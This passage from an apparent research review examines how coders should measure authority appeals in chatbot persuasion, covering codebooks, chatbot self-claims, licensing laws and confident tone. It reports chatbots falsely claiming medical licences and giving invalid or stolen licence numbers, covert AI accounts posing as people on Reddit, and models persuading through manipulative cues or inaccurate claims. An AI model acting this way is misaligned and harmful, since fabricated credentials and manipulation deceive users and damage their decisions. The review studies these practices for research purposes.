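"I have no stake" is almost identical to one of Moore and colleagues' cues. Jones and colleagues' definition excludes it because the phrase mentions no expert, research or institution. Chen and colleagues' definition begins with credibility, which could include impartiality, but impartiality isn't among the three sources of credibility it then lists. A human coder who reads the list literally would not count the phrase, but an LLM tagger might, because it has presumably learned the ordinary meaning of ethos from many other texts.

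None of the sentences gets a definite yes in every column, so the choice of codebook can change both the overall count and which of two chatbots appears to rely on authority more. Under Jones and colleagues' codebook, a chatbot that cites a study in every reply and never mentions itself would score higher than one that constantly claims to be well trained and neutral but cites nothing. Under Moore and colleagues' codebook, the second chatbot would score higher. Chen and colleagues' label could apply to both, so the two chatbots' scores might look alike.

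The same problem would arise if a company changed its chatbot to cite more research. The new version would use more authority under Jones and colleagues' definition, but under Moore and colleagues' definition the extra citations would raise its logos score, not its ethos score.

### Leaving false authority out of the measurements

Researchers can also recognise an authority tactic and then not measure it. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the manipulative cues for their experiments from their own 2024 taxonomy of how AI systems persuade. Its section on deception and lack of transparency includes "fake expertise/false authority". The taxonomy keeps only mechanisms that existing research clearly links to persuasion, so the researchers presumably thought false authority could work.

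For the 2026 experiments, Akbulut and colleagues measured eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning
- making people doubt their environment
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- a false sense of urgency or scarcity

Most of these eight resemble entries in the taxonomy's separate section on manipulative strategies, which includes gaslighting, social pressure and stirring up negative emotions. The eight don't include fake expertise or misrepresenting one's identity, which the taxonomy also lists under deception.

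Akbulut and colleagues say they chose their eight cues after consulting independent experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. They prioritised these cues as the most vital for tracking threats to deliberative autonomy, a person's ability to think a decision through for themselves. That is a good reason to measure fear and gaslighting, which can stop people from thinking clearly. But someone who believes an invented cardiologist is real may weigh the advice carefully and still go wrong, because the information was false.

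But false authority also fits Akbulut and colleagues' own definition of manipulation, which covers misrepresenting information. It may be harder to measure, since a judge can often recognise an appeal to guilt from the wording but has to check whether a cited expert exists. This can't fully explain the omission, because a judge may also need outside facts to recognise a false promise or false urgency.

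The omission affects what the study's results mean. In conversations about public policy, 30.3 percent of the model's responses contained at least one of the eight cues when the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8 percent when they gave it a hidden goal but no such instruction. A response that supported a policy by quoting an invented professor would not count towards either figure unless it also contained one of the cues. A claim that every expert agrees might count as pressure to conform, but the label would then record the pressure and not the false expertise.

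The model without instructions to use manipulative tactics was also told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. If the researchers had counted false authority, they could have checked whether the model followed that instruction. They did ask participants how knowledgeable and objective the model seemed, but those ratings could show only whether it came across as an authority, not whether it did so without deception.

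"False authority" is also narrower than the labels in the other codebooks. Jones and colleagues count an accurate citation of a NASA study as authority, but it isn't false authority. The 2024 taxonomy also puts some related cues under a different heading. For example, it classifies a chatbot's job title, such as "tutor", as a cue that makes the chatbot seem human, though the title could also make it seem qualified to teach. A researcher who adopted only the entry on false authority would therefore miss many of the ways a chatbot can look like an expert.

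### Comparing percentages across studies

Three of these studies report how often authority appeared, or give enough detail to work it out:

| Study | What the coder labelled | Share with authority or ethos |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Whole conversations with an LLM persuader | 6.5% |
| *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* | Single turns by human persuaders | 6.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Forum replies by people | About 31% |

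The 6.5 percent figure is a share of conversations and the 6.6 percent figure is a share of turns, so they can't be compared directly. The two measures can differ widely. In the donation study, another label, rational and impact appeals, made up 9.2 percent of persuader turns but appeared in 56 percent of dialogues. The 697 authority turns must also have been spread across many more than 6.6 percent of the dialogues, because to fit into so few, they would have had to fill nearly every persuader turn in them.

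The donation figure also depends on which turns it includes. About 44 percent of persuader turns were greetings, acknowledgements and other conversation management. Without those, the authority group would make up nearly 12 percent of the remaining turns.

Coders also need to know how prominent an appeal must be. Jones and colleagues instructed their tagger to ignore minor or incidental uses. In the donation study, a brief mention of an expert would go unlabeled if the tagger rated something else in the turn as more important. Chen and colleagues' tagger recorded whether a reply used ethos at all, so a single remark in a long reply could be enough. This lower threshold probably explains part of their higher figure.

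Chen and colleagues' choice of replies may have further raised the amount of ethos in their sample. For each reply that had changed the original poster's mind, they picked one that hadn't. Replies that added ethos to other strategies tended to succeed more often, so a sample in which half the replies succeeded probably contains more ethos than the forum as a whole.

Moore and colleagues report average scores across messages, so their results don't fit in the table. An average of 0.2 could mean that one message in five scored 1, or that one in ten scored 2. Converting the average into a share of messages would require the individual scores.

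Even if every study used the same codebook, the topic of conversation would affect how often persuaders appeal to authority. A persuader discussing a probability puzzle can work through the calculation, and Jones and colleagues found mathematics in 45 percent of conversations with an LLM persuader. Someone arguing about fracking on Reddit can't settle the question that way and has more reason to cite personal experience or an expert. Comparing these studies therefore can't show whether chatbots appeal to authority more than people do.

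Researchers can compare two codebooks by applying both to the same transcripts, but they may lose most of the detail. The donation study's researchers compared their 41 strategies with an earlier scheme of 10 in this way. The schemes differed so much that the researchers merged each into three broad groups: persuasive appeals, persuasive questions and everything else. After the merge, they could no longer see authority as a separate tactic.

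Comparisons within one study are safer because the definition and the unit stay the same, but they can still mislead. Jones and colleagues found authority in 5.9 percent of conversations with a human persuader and 6.5 percent of those with an LLM. They warn that their scheme, developed and tested on LLM conversations, may miss tactics that mainly humans use. If human persuaders often mentioned their jobs or studies and LLMs didn't, but the scheme missed those mentions, the two figures would look just as similar.

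## How should a coder treat expertise the chatbot claims for itself?

Chatbots can vouch for themselves in several ways, some of which have no human equivalent. Suppose someone can't sleep after a car crash and asks a chatbot whether talking about the crash would help. The table gives six invented replies.

| Kind of self-claim | Example |
|---|---|
| False human credential | "As a trauma counsellor, I've seen talking help." |
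| Expert persona | "Dr Maya here. I ask all my patients to talk about it." |
| Training or reading | "I've learned from more trauma research than any therapist could read." |
| Neutrality | "I don't sell therapy, so I can be frank. Talking helps." |
| Checking or analysis | "I've compared the main treatment guidelines, and they recommend talking." |
| No claim | "Talk to someone you trust this week." |

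The trauma counsellor and Dr Maya are both fictional, but the model made up the counsellor, while the operator (the company that runs the chatbot) wrote Dr Maya into the model's instructions. Neither users nor a coder who has only the transcript can tell the difference. Researchers can learn little from Dr Maya's replies about how readily a model invents credentials, because the model was following instructions. For a study of what users read, though, the two replies are equally false.

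Real personas can mix the two. Character.AI is a website where users create characters for other people to talk to. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a lawsuit against the site's owner, describes a character called Emilie, whose page read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." A state investigator told Emilie that he felt sad and empty. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed a degree from Imperial College London and seven years of practice, and gave an invalid Pennsylvania licence number. The title of doctor came from the character's page, but the model probably made up the licence number, unless the character's creator had supplied it.

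The investigator had asked Emilie whether it held a Pennsylvania licence. In *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, White (2026) also used prompts to get false Pennsylvania licence numbers from characters on five other sites. An answer to a direct question is still a self-claim, but a study that asks every chatbot for its licence will find many more self-claims than a study of ordinary conversations. Coders should therefore note whether the claim answered a user's question.

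When a chatbot claims to have checked something, a record of the checking may exist, which is unusual for a claim of expertise. If the chatbot can search the web, its log shows which pages it opened. If the log is empty, "I've compared the main treatment guidelines" can only mean that the model is drawing on its training, which is probably not how the user will read it. The sentence also appeals to third-party authority by mentioning guidelines, so if the codebook has separate labels for the two kinds of appeal, the coder should apply both.

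### Self-claims by covert chatbots

In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) counted self-claims by chatbots that were free to pose as people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts, without telling users, on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that Chen and colleagues also studied. According to public disclosures, the researchers instructed the models not to prioritise ethical considerations. After the experiment became public, the forum's moderators released an archive of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them, from 33 accounts.

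Their authority labels come from a scheme that Emily Bender and colleagues published in 2011 for arguments between Wikipedia editors. It has six types, and one comment can contain several.

| Type of authority | What counts | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| External | Outside sources such as laws, research reports and published material | 74.8% |
| Experiential | First-person claims based on direct experience | 64.7% |
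| Social expectations | What a wider group supposedly believes or expects | 15.5% |
| Institutional | A position in an organisation, or a governing authority | 6.5% |
| Credentials | Formal education, training or professional expertise | 3.9% |
| Forum | The platform's own rules and norms | 0.1% |

Unlike Chen and colleagues' single ethos label, this scheme separates most self-claims from appeals to other people. The exception is the institutional type, which could cover both a speaker who claims to run a school and one who cites the school board.

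The figure for credentials may understate how often the accounts posed as experts. Jaidka and Ahmed also coded the comments for adopted identities, meaning first-person claims to be a certain kind of person, and found them in 42.9 percent. Their examples of professional identities are a lawyer, a medical worker and a trauma counsellor. Other adopted identities, such as an immigrant or a veteran, involve no professional expertise, and the published totals don't separate the two groups.

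The tagger may also have labeled some professional claims as experience. One account wrote "I work in tech" before praising construction workers it claimed to have met. A job is a kind of professional expertise, but the tagger's instructions define credentials more narrowly, as "formal expertise or training". A tagger could reasonably label the remark as experience and leave credentials blank. The 3.9 percent may therefore count claims of degrees and formal qualifications more than claims of expertise in general.

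Conversely, the tagger may have applied the experience label too freely. It found appeals to experience in 991 comments but adopted identities in only 657, so at least 334 comments were tagged for experience but not for an adopted identity. Those tags could be correct, since anyone can write "I've been through this myself" without adopting an identity.

It's hard to tell which, because Jaidka and Ahmed report no agreement figure for the authority labels. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, did all the labelling. The paper's kappa of 0.835 measures how well two people agreed on a different set of labels, for cognitive biases such as confirmation bias. For authority, they rely on an earlier study that validated the same scheme on similar material. For identity, they reviewed 50 comments that the model had marked as containing it and 50 that it hadn't, and found no systematic errors.

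The percentages also depend on how the Zurich researchers chose what to post. For each thread, they generated sixteen candidate replies, and an LLM judge selected the one to post through a tournament. If the judge favoured replies with citations and personal stories, the posted comments would contain more of both than the models' replies normally do.

The covert accounts made authority claims in nearly every comment and cited outside sources more than experience. Human commenters on the same forum seem to argue differently. Jaidka and Ahmed cite earlier work in which most human counter-arguments contained no authority claim, and those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources. Chen and colleagues' figure of about 31 percent for ethos in human replies is consistent with this, though they used a different definition and tagger.

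None of these human figures comes from the threads where the AI accounts posted, and Jaidka and Ahmed say that comparison still needs to be done. Length might explain part of the gap, because the AI comments had a median of 226 words, long enough for a personal story and a statistic. A fair comparison would use human comments of about the same length.

### What carries over to a disclosed chatbot

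Claims of personal experience should carry over least from human persuaders to chatbots, because someone who knows they are talking to software has little reason to believe it once worked in tech. Disclosure doesn't prevent chatbots from making such claims, though. Legal Reader's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.AI, Claims Chabots Posed as Licensed Medical Professionals* quotes Character.AI as saying that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer that characters aren't real people, yet its character Emilie still claimed seven years of practice.

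Citing outside sources should carry over best, because a chatbot doesn't need a human identity to mention a law or a report. But 74.8 percent is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary assistant cites them, because the covert accounts were there to win arguments and most people who ask an assistant about trains or tax aren't arguing with it.

A disclosed chatbot can replace human credentials with claims about its training, its reading or its neutrality. The covert accounts had good reason to avoid such claims, since "I was trained on millions of documents" would have given them away. The corpus is therefore no evidence of how common these claims are in ordinary chatbot conversations. The six types also don't handle them well, and a claim of neutrality fits none of the types. Credentials include "training", which for a doctor means years of supervised hospital work but for a language model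 means adjusting numbers until it predicts text well. An LLM tagger might miss the difference and code a chatbot's claim about its training as a credential.

### Three possible rules

A codebook could treat the chatbot's own authority in at least three ways. It could count only the chatbot's explicit claims to expertise. It could count every turn as an authority appeal because the speaker is a chatbot. Or it could record the chatbot's status once per conversation, as a condition, and count explicit claims separately.

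Two conversations with a disclosed chatbot could each be twenty replies long, with the chatbot vouching for itself in three replies of the first and none of the second.

| Rule | Three replies with self-claims | No self-claims |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit claims only | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Status counts in every turn | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Status once, claims separately | 3 of 20, disclosed chatbot | 0 of 20, disclosed chatbot |

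The best argument for counting only explicit claims is that coders can identify them from the text alone. Two coders reading the same sentence have a fair chance of agreeing, and the count includes only tactics, not conditions. Moore and colleagues' instruction not to assume credibility follows this approach.

"Explicit" should cover any sentence that asserts or presupposes that the speaker has some special standing. Dr Maya's "I ask all my patients to talk about it" doesn't state that she is a clinician, but it makes no sense unless she is one. A coder who required the words "I am a doctor" would miss it. "Talk to someone you trust this week" doesn't count, because anybody could say it.

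A rule based only on a sentence's wording has a more serious weakness when researchers combine transcripts from different settings. "I have nothing to gain from this" may suggest a disinterested stranger on Reddit but a machine without motives in a chatbot app. The rule gives both the same label, so the coded data don't record the difference.

People who favour counting status in every turn can point to Jones and colleagues' static hints, which swayed some participants without containing any reasons or self-claims. The explicit rule would record no authority there, even though something about the source may have influenced participants. Similarly, Bickman's security guard always wore his uniform, so his status was visible whatever he was saying.

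But coders using this rule can't distinguish a chatbot that claims great expertise from one that claims little, and the rule settles by definition whether chatbots use more authority than people do. It also assumes that being a chatbot adds authority for every reader, which isn't true. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) point out in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that one user may take an answer as expertise while another takes the same answer as scripted corporate messaging.

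They base part of their argument on transcripts from DebunkBot, a chatbot that earlier researchers built to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some users resisted it because of what they thought it was. One called it an AI model that "can't distinguish nuance" and believes whatever people write. Labelling every DebunkBot turn as an authority appeal would credit the chatbot with authority even in conversations where the user dismissed it because of its status.

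Recording the chatbot's status once avoids most of these problems. The count of explicit claims stays meaningful, and anyone who later combines the data can compare disclosed chatbots with covert ones, or general assistants with personas. Recording it takes little work, because the researcher usually knows the status without reading the transcript.

This rule goes wrong when status changes during the conversation. A user may think Dr Maya is a person until they ask and learn in the tenth reply that she is software. The coder should then record in the status field when the user found out. A persona is also harder to classify than a plain chatbot. The Dr Maya persona belongs in the status field because the operator chose it for the whole conversation, but "I ask all my patients" belongs in the count because the chatbot said it at a particular point. If the app also prints "Dr Maya" above every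 message, that label is part of the interface.

The status field also can't show what the user believed, because people can mistake a human for an AI, as many of Jones and colleagues' participants did. Wardle and colleagues recommend finding out how users picture the chatbot before and during the conversation. Some may imagine that it draws on all available knowledge, and others that it is politically biased.

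Recording status once and counting explicit claims separately is the most useful of the three rules. In a study of a single disclosed chatbot, it gives the same counts as the explicit rule because the status field never varies, but the field helps when someone compares that study with another.

### Testing whether a self-claim is true

Coders need to decide separately whether the chatbot claims expertise and whether it has the expertise it claims. Combining the two decisions makes the counts unstable. Suppose a codebook labels only false claims of competence, and a chatbot tells every user that it can read an X-ray as well as a radiologist. If the company then replaces the model with one that can, the authority count drops to zero even though users read the same sentence.

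The distinction also affects whether a claim is manipulative. An accurate statement of a model's test performance can be part of rational persuasion. A made-up licence misrepresents information, but *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) calls output manipulative only if it is also likely to damage the person's decision-making.

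The philosopher Douglas Walton treated an appeal to expert opinion as a reasonable argument that stands until someone finds a problem with it. He listed six critical questions for finding such problems, which a coder can use to judge whether an appeal is warranted. He had human experts in mind, but the questions can be adapted to chatbots.

| Walton's question | What to check when a chatbot is its own expert |
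|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is the source as an expert? | Test results for this model and version |
| Field: is the source an expert in the relevant field? | Whether the tests covered this kind of task |
| Opinion: what did the source say that supports the claim? | The wording of the reply |
| Trustworthiness: is the source personally reliable? | The operator's instructions and interests |
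| Consistency: do other experts agree? | Guidelines, reviews or a human specialist |
| Backup evidence: does the opinion rest on evidence? | The reasons and sources in the reply |

The questions about expertise, field and trustworthiness test the chatbot's claim about itself, while those about consistency and backup evidence test its advice. The advice can be sound even if the claim is false. Emilie had no licence but might still have been right that the investigator's symptoms suggested depression. A coder shouldn't mark the claim to be a doctor as warranted just because the advice was good.

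The opinion question normally helps coders catch people who exaggerate what an expert said. It is much less useful here because the expert's exact words are in the transcript.

Claims to hold a human licence are the easiest to judge. A coder can mark them false without looking anything up, since licensing boards license people. The San Francisco Standard's *Fake credentials, stolen licenses* (2025) reports that therapy bots from at least two companies insisted they were board-certified and used the licence numbers of real therapists. Anyone who looked up one of those numbers might find a valid licence and wrongly conclude that the bot was telling the truth.

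A claim to be *authorised* is trickier, because a coder who treats every such claim as a lie may be wrong. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), a law firm's review of state rules, describes pilot programmes in Utah that let AI systems do some of a prescriber's work. Under one agreement, Legion Health's chatbot can authorise refills of psychiatric medication. If that chatbot told a patient in the pilot that it could renew a prescription, the statement could be true. "I'm a licensed prescriber" would still be false, because Utah has suspended enforcement of certain licensing rules without licensing the AI.

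Tests now show that some claims of competence are accurate. For several years, leading language models have scored above the pass mark on practice questions for medical licensing exams, so a chatbot built on one can truthfully say that it answers those questions at the standard required of doctors. But Walton's field question still applies, because answering exam questions is different from diagnosing a patient. Exam questions contain the facts needed to answer them, while a frightened person may leave out the most important symptom. So "I do well on medical exams" may be true even if "I can diagnose you as well as your doctor can" is false or untested.

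Utah's pilots also show what better evidence could look like. In one, Nolla Health uses AI to prescribe topical acne medication from photographs of the face. Physicians review every prescription at first. They can move towards checking a sample only if the system reaches 95 percent agreement and misses none of the cases in which it should have stopped. Meeting that standard would support a claim to competence only in prescribing this kind of medication for acne. A chatbot that called itself "clinically proven" on the same evidence would be overstating the result.

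A coder often can't check a chatbot's claims about what it has read, because companies seldom publish a full list of their training data and a model may not reliably reproduce what was in it. "I've learned from more trauma research than any therapist could read" may well be true as a statement about quantity. But it also suggests that the chatbot understands trauma better than a therapist does, and the amount of text can't establish that.

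A chatbot's claim to be neutral is hard to check for a different reason. To answer Walton's trustworthiness question, a coder would need the operator's instructions and some knowledge of its business, which the transcript doesn't include. For example, "I don't sell therapy" could mislead if the operator earns a fee whenever a user books a therapist.

Whether coders can check a claim depends partly on what the researcher has kept. They can easily test "I've compared the main treatment guidelines" if they have the chatbot's search log, but can't check it otherwise. A codebook should therefore let coders mark warrant as true, false, uncheckable or not checked. Leaving out "not checked" would push busy coders towards one of the other options, and an LLM tagger would probably guess.

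### Laws against implying a licence

Lawmakers, like coders, have to decide which words amount to a claim of expertise. California already prohibited people from using certain titles, letters and phrases to falsely imply that they held a healthcare licence. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes those prohibitions enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its advertising or functionality.

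The law also prohibits any term or phrase that "indicates or implies" that a licensed human is providing the advice. "I ask all my patients" could well qualify, since it implies a clinician without naming one. AB 489 is therefore close to the version of the explicit rule that includes presupposed expertise, but it covers only healthcare licences. It probably doesn't apply to a chatbot that boasts about its reading or its neutrality, since neither boast implies a licence.

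AB 489 makes each use of a prohibited term a separate violation, so if Dr Maya signed twenty replies with an unlawful title, that could be twenty violations. A coder who recorded the persona once, as a condition, would have a single entry for the same conversation. Counting each use serves California's aim of a penalty that grows with repetition, but a researcher who counted every signature would mostly be measuring the length of the conversation.

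The boards that license health professionals enforce AB 489 and can ask a court for an injunction. They don't seem to have brought a public case under it.

Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI's owner relies on an older law, the Medical Practice Act, which bans practising medicine without a licence. The state doesn't need to show that anyone was injured. Holland & Knight describe the lawsuit as the first by a state medical board to allege that a chatbot practised medicine without authorisation. They say that in many states, using a protected title or claiming credentials may be enough to break the law, whatever the company intended.

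Character.AI responds that it tells users, in disclaimers, to treat everything a character says as fiction. This may affect whether a court finds that anyone could reasonably have believed Emilie. A coder should note the disclaimer in the record of conditions and still label "I actually am licensed in PA" as a self-claim. Deleting the label because of the disclaimer would hide the conflict between the site's disclaimers and its characters' claims, which a researcher might want to study.

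Another lawsuit concerns advice given without any claim of expertise. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis, lawsuit alleges* describes a complaint against OpenAI by David Rosenthal, who spent several weeks in hospital in 2025. He alleges that ChatGPT advised him on medications and doses, and argues that this breaks California's law against practising medicine without a licence. According to the complaint, he asked whether he could take an antihistamine after Adderall, and ChatGPT replied, "it's okay to take one (25mg) now".

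That sentence doesn't mention a licence, a degree or any training, so it probably wouldn't violate AB 489, which depends on words that imply a licensed human. A coder looking for self-claims would leave it blank. Rosenthal argues that ChatGPT did a doctor's job, whether or not it ever claimed to be a doctor.

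## Is a confident, expert tone an authority appeal?

The medication advice in Rosenthal's complaint sounds like a doctor's because it gives an exact dose without hedging. Chatbots write like this about many subjects, so coders need a rule for replies that sound expert without claiming or citing expertise.

Tone alone doesn't fit the definition of an authority appeal, because a speaker can sound confident without citing their own authority, or anyone else's, as a reason to believe the claim. Tone is a source cue, like the uniform in Bickman's experiment, but a coder can record it because it shows up in the transcript.

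### What makes a reply sound expert

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether putting a wool jumper in the freezer will get rid of moths. Here is an invented reply in a confident version:

> Freezing definitely works. Clothes-moth larvae feed on keratin, the protein in wool, and two weeks at −18 °C kills both larvae and eggs.

And here is a hedged version:

> I'm not certain, but I think freezing works. Clothes-moth larvae seem to feed on keratin, the protein in wool, and two weeks at −18 °C probably kills both larvae and eggs.

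Both versions make the same factual claims and differ only in how confidently the chatbot states them. Researchers who vary tone this way can't make the chatbot hedge too much. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a model for 50 answers to one question, at five levels of confidence, all conveying the same core answer. But at the lowest level the model has to decline to reply, so it can't convey that answer.

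*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) counts three kinds of confidence marker. Hedges, such as "maybe" and "probably", express caution. Boosters, such as "deeply", express a high degree, and maximizers, such as "completely" and "definitely", express an extreme one. Other features can also make a reply sound expert, but each may have an ordinary explanation.

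| Feature | Example | Ordinary reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Few hedges | "Freezing works." | The fact is well established |
| Certainty markers | "Freezing definitely works." | The user sounded worried |
| Technical vocabulary | "keratin" | It's the correct word |
| Impersonal summary | "The evidence shows that freezing works." | The chatbot is reporting research |
| Length and completeness | Separate paragraphs on freezing, washing and traps | The user asked a broad question |

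Only the impersonal summary could be an authority appeal in its own right. A phrase such as "the evidence shows" refers to research, so it fits Jones and colleagues' definition even though it names no study. Coders should label it as an appeal to an unnamed third party and leave it out of any rating of tone, so that they don't count the same phrase twice.

### Measuring overconfidence

A confident tone misleads people only if the speaker is wrong more often than the tone suggests. Calibration is the match between how confident a speaker sounds and how often the speaker is right. The simplest measure of a mismatch is:

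overconfidence = mean expressed confidence − accuracy

Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions, six with "definitely" and four with "probably". A panel of readers takes "definitely" to mean a 95 percent chance of being right and "probably" to mean 60 percent.

| Wording | Answers | Confidence expressed | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Definitely" | 6 | 95% | 4 |
| "Probably" | 4 | 60% | 3 |

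The mean expressed confidence is (6 × 95 + 4 × 60) ÷ 10, or 81 percent. Seven of the ten answers are right, so accuracy is 70 percent and overconfidence is 11 percentage points.

This figure understates the problem because the chatbot is overconfident when it writes "definitely" and underconfident when it writes "probably", and the two errors partly cancel. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using expected calibration error. This measure groups answers by confidence, takes the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. In the example, the gaps are about 28 points for "definitely" and 15 for "probably", and the weighted average is 23 points.

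Both measures require turning words into percentages. A different panel might take "probably" to mean 75 percent, which would raise the overconfidence figure to 17 points even if the answers stayed the same.

A chatbot's wording can be a poor guide to the probability the model assigns to its answer, so that probability may not be a good measure of how confident the wording sounds. Steyvers and colleagues compared the internal confidence of three models with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. Given one right answer and one wrong answer chosen at random, the models assigned the right one a higher probability about 75 to 78 percent of the time. Readers were more confident in the right one only 59 to 60 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The models' probabilities therefore contained some information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but most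 of it didn't reach readers through the explanations.

Those models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old, but language models still have difficulty putting uncertainty into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well language models explain likelihood and uncertainty in ordinary language. They were generally consistent but miscalibrated, and did worst at explaining uncertainty. Giving them better statistics didn't fix the problem by itself, which suggests that it arises when the model chooses its words.

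### How readers respond to hedges and length

Hedges strongly affect how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. The table shows a few of them.

| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
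| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

In a simulated trivia task, people relied more on answers introduced with "I would answer it's" than on those introduced with "I'm pretty sure it's", even though the first phrase doesn't mention how sure the speaker is. Readers may take a plain statement as fairly confident unless something suggests otherwise. If so, a coder who looks only for words like "definitely" would miss much of what makes an answer sound certain. The task didn't use real chatbot answers, so the exact percentages may not carry over to ordinary use.

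Steyvers and colleagues used real model output. In their second experiment, 179 people read explanations at three levels of confidence and three lengths, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They trusted answers most when the explanation said "I am sure", less when it said "I am somewhat sure", and least when it said "I am not sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare verdict of about nine words. But the long explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

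These versions differed in content as well as tone. For a question about two colliding carts, the confident explanation gave reasons for the answer, while an unsure one gave reasons to doubt it. Readers may have responded to both the reasons and the tone. Longer explanations also had room for more reasons, so the effect of length isn't purely a matter of style either.

Hedges can also help people reach the right answer, depending on what other information they have. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave yes-or-no medical questions to 404 people, most of whom had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. In two of the groups, a random half of the AI's answers contained a hedge. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people agree with the system less often and get more questions right. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear,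 but..." had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

Because the researchers placed the hedges at random, people couldn't use them to tell which answers were wrong. The hedges probably helped because participants could look elsewhere and the system was wrong often enough that extra caution was worthwhile. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. When those researchers selected the cases in which the tone matched the model's internal confidence, participants judged the model's reliability better but didn't answer more questions correctly.

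Kim and colleagues' result is also a reason not to treat all hedges alike. In marketing research they cite, Oba and Berger found that first-person hedges such as "I feel like" persuade people more than impersonal ones such as "It feels like". A first-person hedge can sound like a sincere opinion in a product review but like a warning in medical advice. Hedging may even add credibility if it makes a chatbot seem honest about its limits, so a coder shouldn't assume that a hedged reply has no authority.

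### Confident wording or more information?

Chatbots may persuade people mainly because they provide a lot of information, and informative passages can sound authoritative. Liu and colleagues' study shows how hard it is to separate the information from the authoritative tone. People took a quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human tried to steer them towards a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The humans earned a bonus when they succeeded. People went along with Claude 68 percent of the time and with the humans 60 percent.

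Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans, and used about seven times as many difficult words. The researchers then tested whether word count, emotional tone, hedges, boosters and maximizers could explain Claude's advantage. When they analysed all five together, only maximizers still helped to explain it. Claude also hedged less than the humans, but hedging didn't predict whether people went along with the persuader.

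Liu and colleagues treat this result with caution because the analysis was exploratory and maximizers may be a proxy for some other feature that they didn't measure. DeepSeek v3, which they tested in a second study, used maximizers more than Claude did but was less persuasive overall.

Two larger projects suggest instead that chatbots persuade through information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on political persuasion with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people in the UK. The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as storytelling or appealing to moral values. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, and was 27 percent more persuasive than just telling them to be as persuasive as possible.

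Strategies that produced more checkable factual claims tended to persuade more (r = 0.76), though the correlation is very imprecise (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99). Each extra claim went with a further 0.3 percentage points of attitude change. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so the claims didn't have to be true to persuade.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against skilled human persuaders. Across 18,978 conversations, the AI was more persuasive than every group of humans, including elite competitive debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half.

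The researchers then made the AI write messages about as long as the debaters' and at about the same speed. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its advantage of 4.1 percentage points over coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of *accurate* claims explained 75 percent.

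In these conversations, the AI used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the humans, and adjusting for all three didn't reduce its advantage. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' result, but the experiments differed. Liu and colleagues used an older model and quiz questions with two possible answers, where a firm "definitely" may be enough to settle a doubt. The 2026 experiments on attitudes were about policy, and the researchers told the AI to provide information, so facts may have mattered more and wording less.

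The evidence for information as the main cause is strong but incomplete. Making the AI write less and more slowly changed the length and speed of its messages as well as the number of claims. When the researchers included both claims and words in one model, claims were more strongly linked to persuasion, which is evidence against length being the only cause. But they can't tell why more claims persuade people. They raise the possibility that people take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one, in which case information would work partly as a cue, much like a confident tone.

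Coders can easily mistake dense information for an authoritative style because both remind them of expert writing. A reply with six figures and three technical terms sounds like a specialist wrote it, even if every sentence is hedged. Coders can use the moth replies to check for this mistake. "Freezing definitely works", on its own, is very confident but contains almost no information, while the hedged version contains several facts. A coder who rates the hedged version as more confident is probably responding to the information.

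The best safeguard is to count factual claims separately from tone. A language model can do much of the counting. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 project, GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. If researchers don't separate the two and find that an "authoritative style" predicts persuasion, they won't know whether the style or the facts persuaded people.

### Three ways to code tone

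Coders could leave tone out of the codebook, rate it on a scale, or record it only when the chatbot's confidence exceeds its accuracy.

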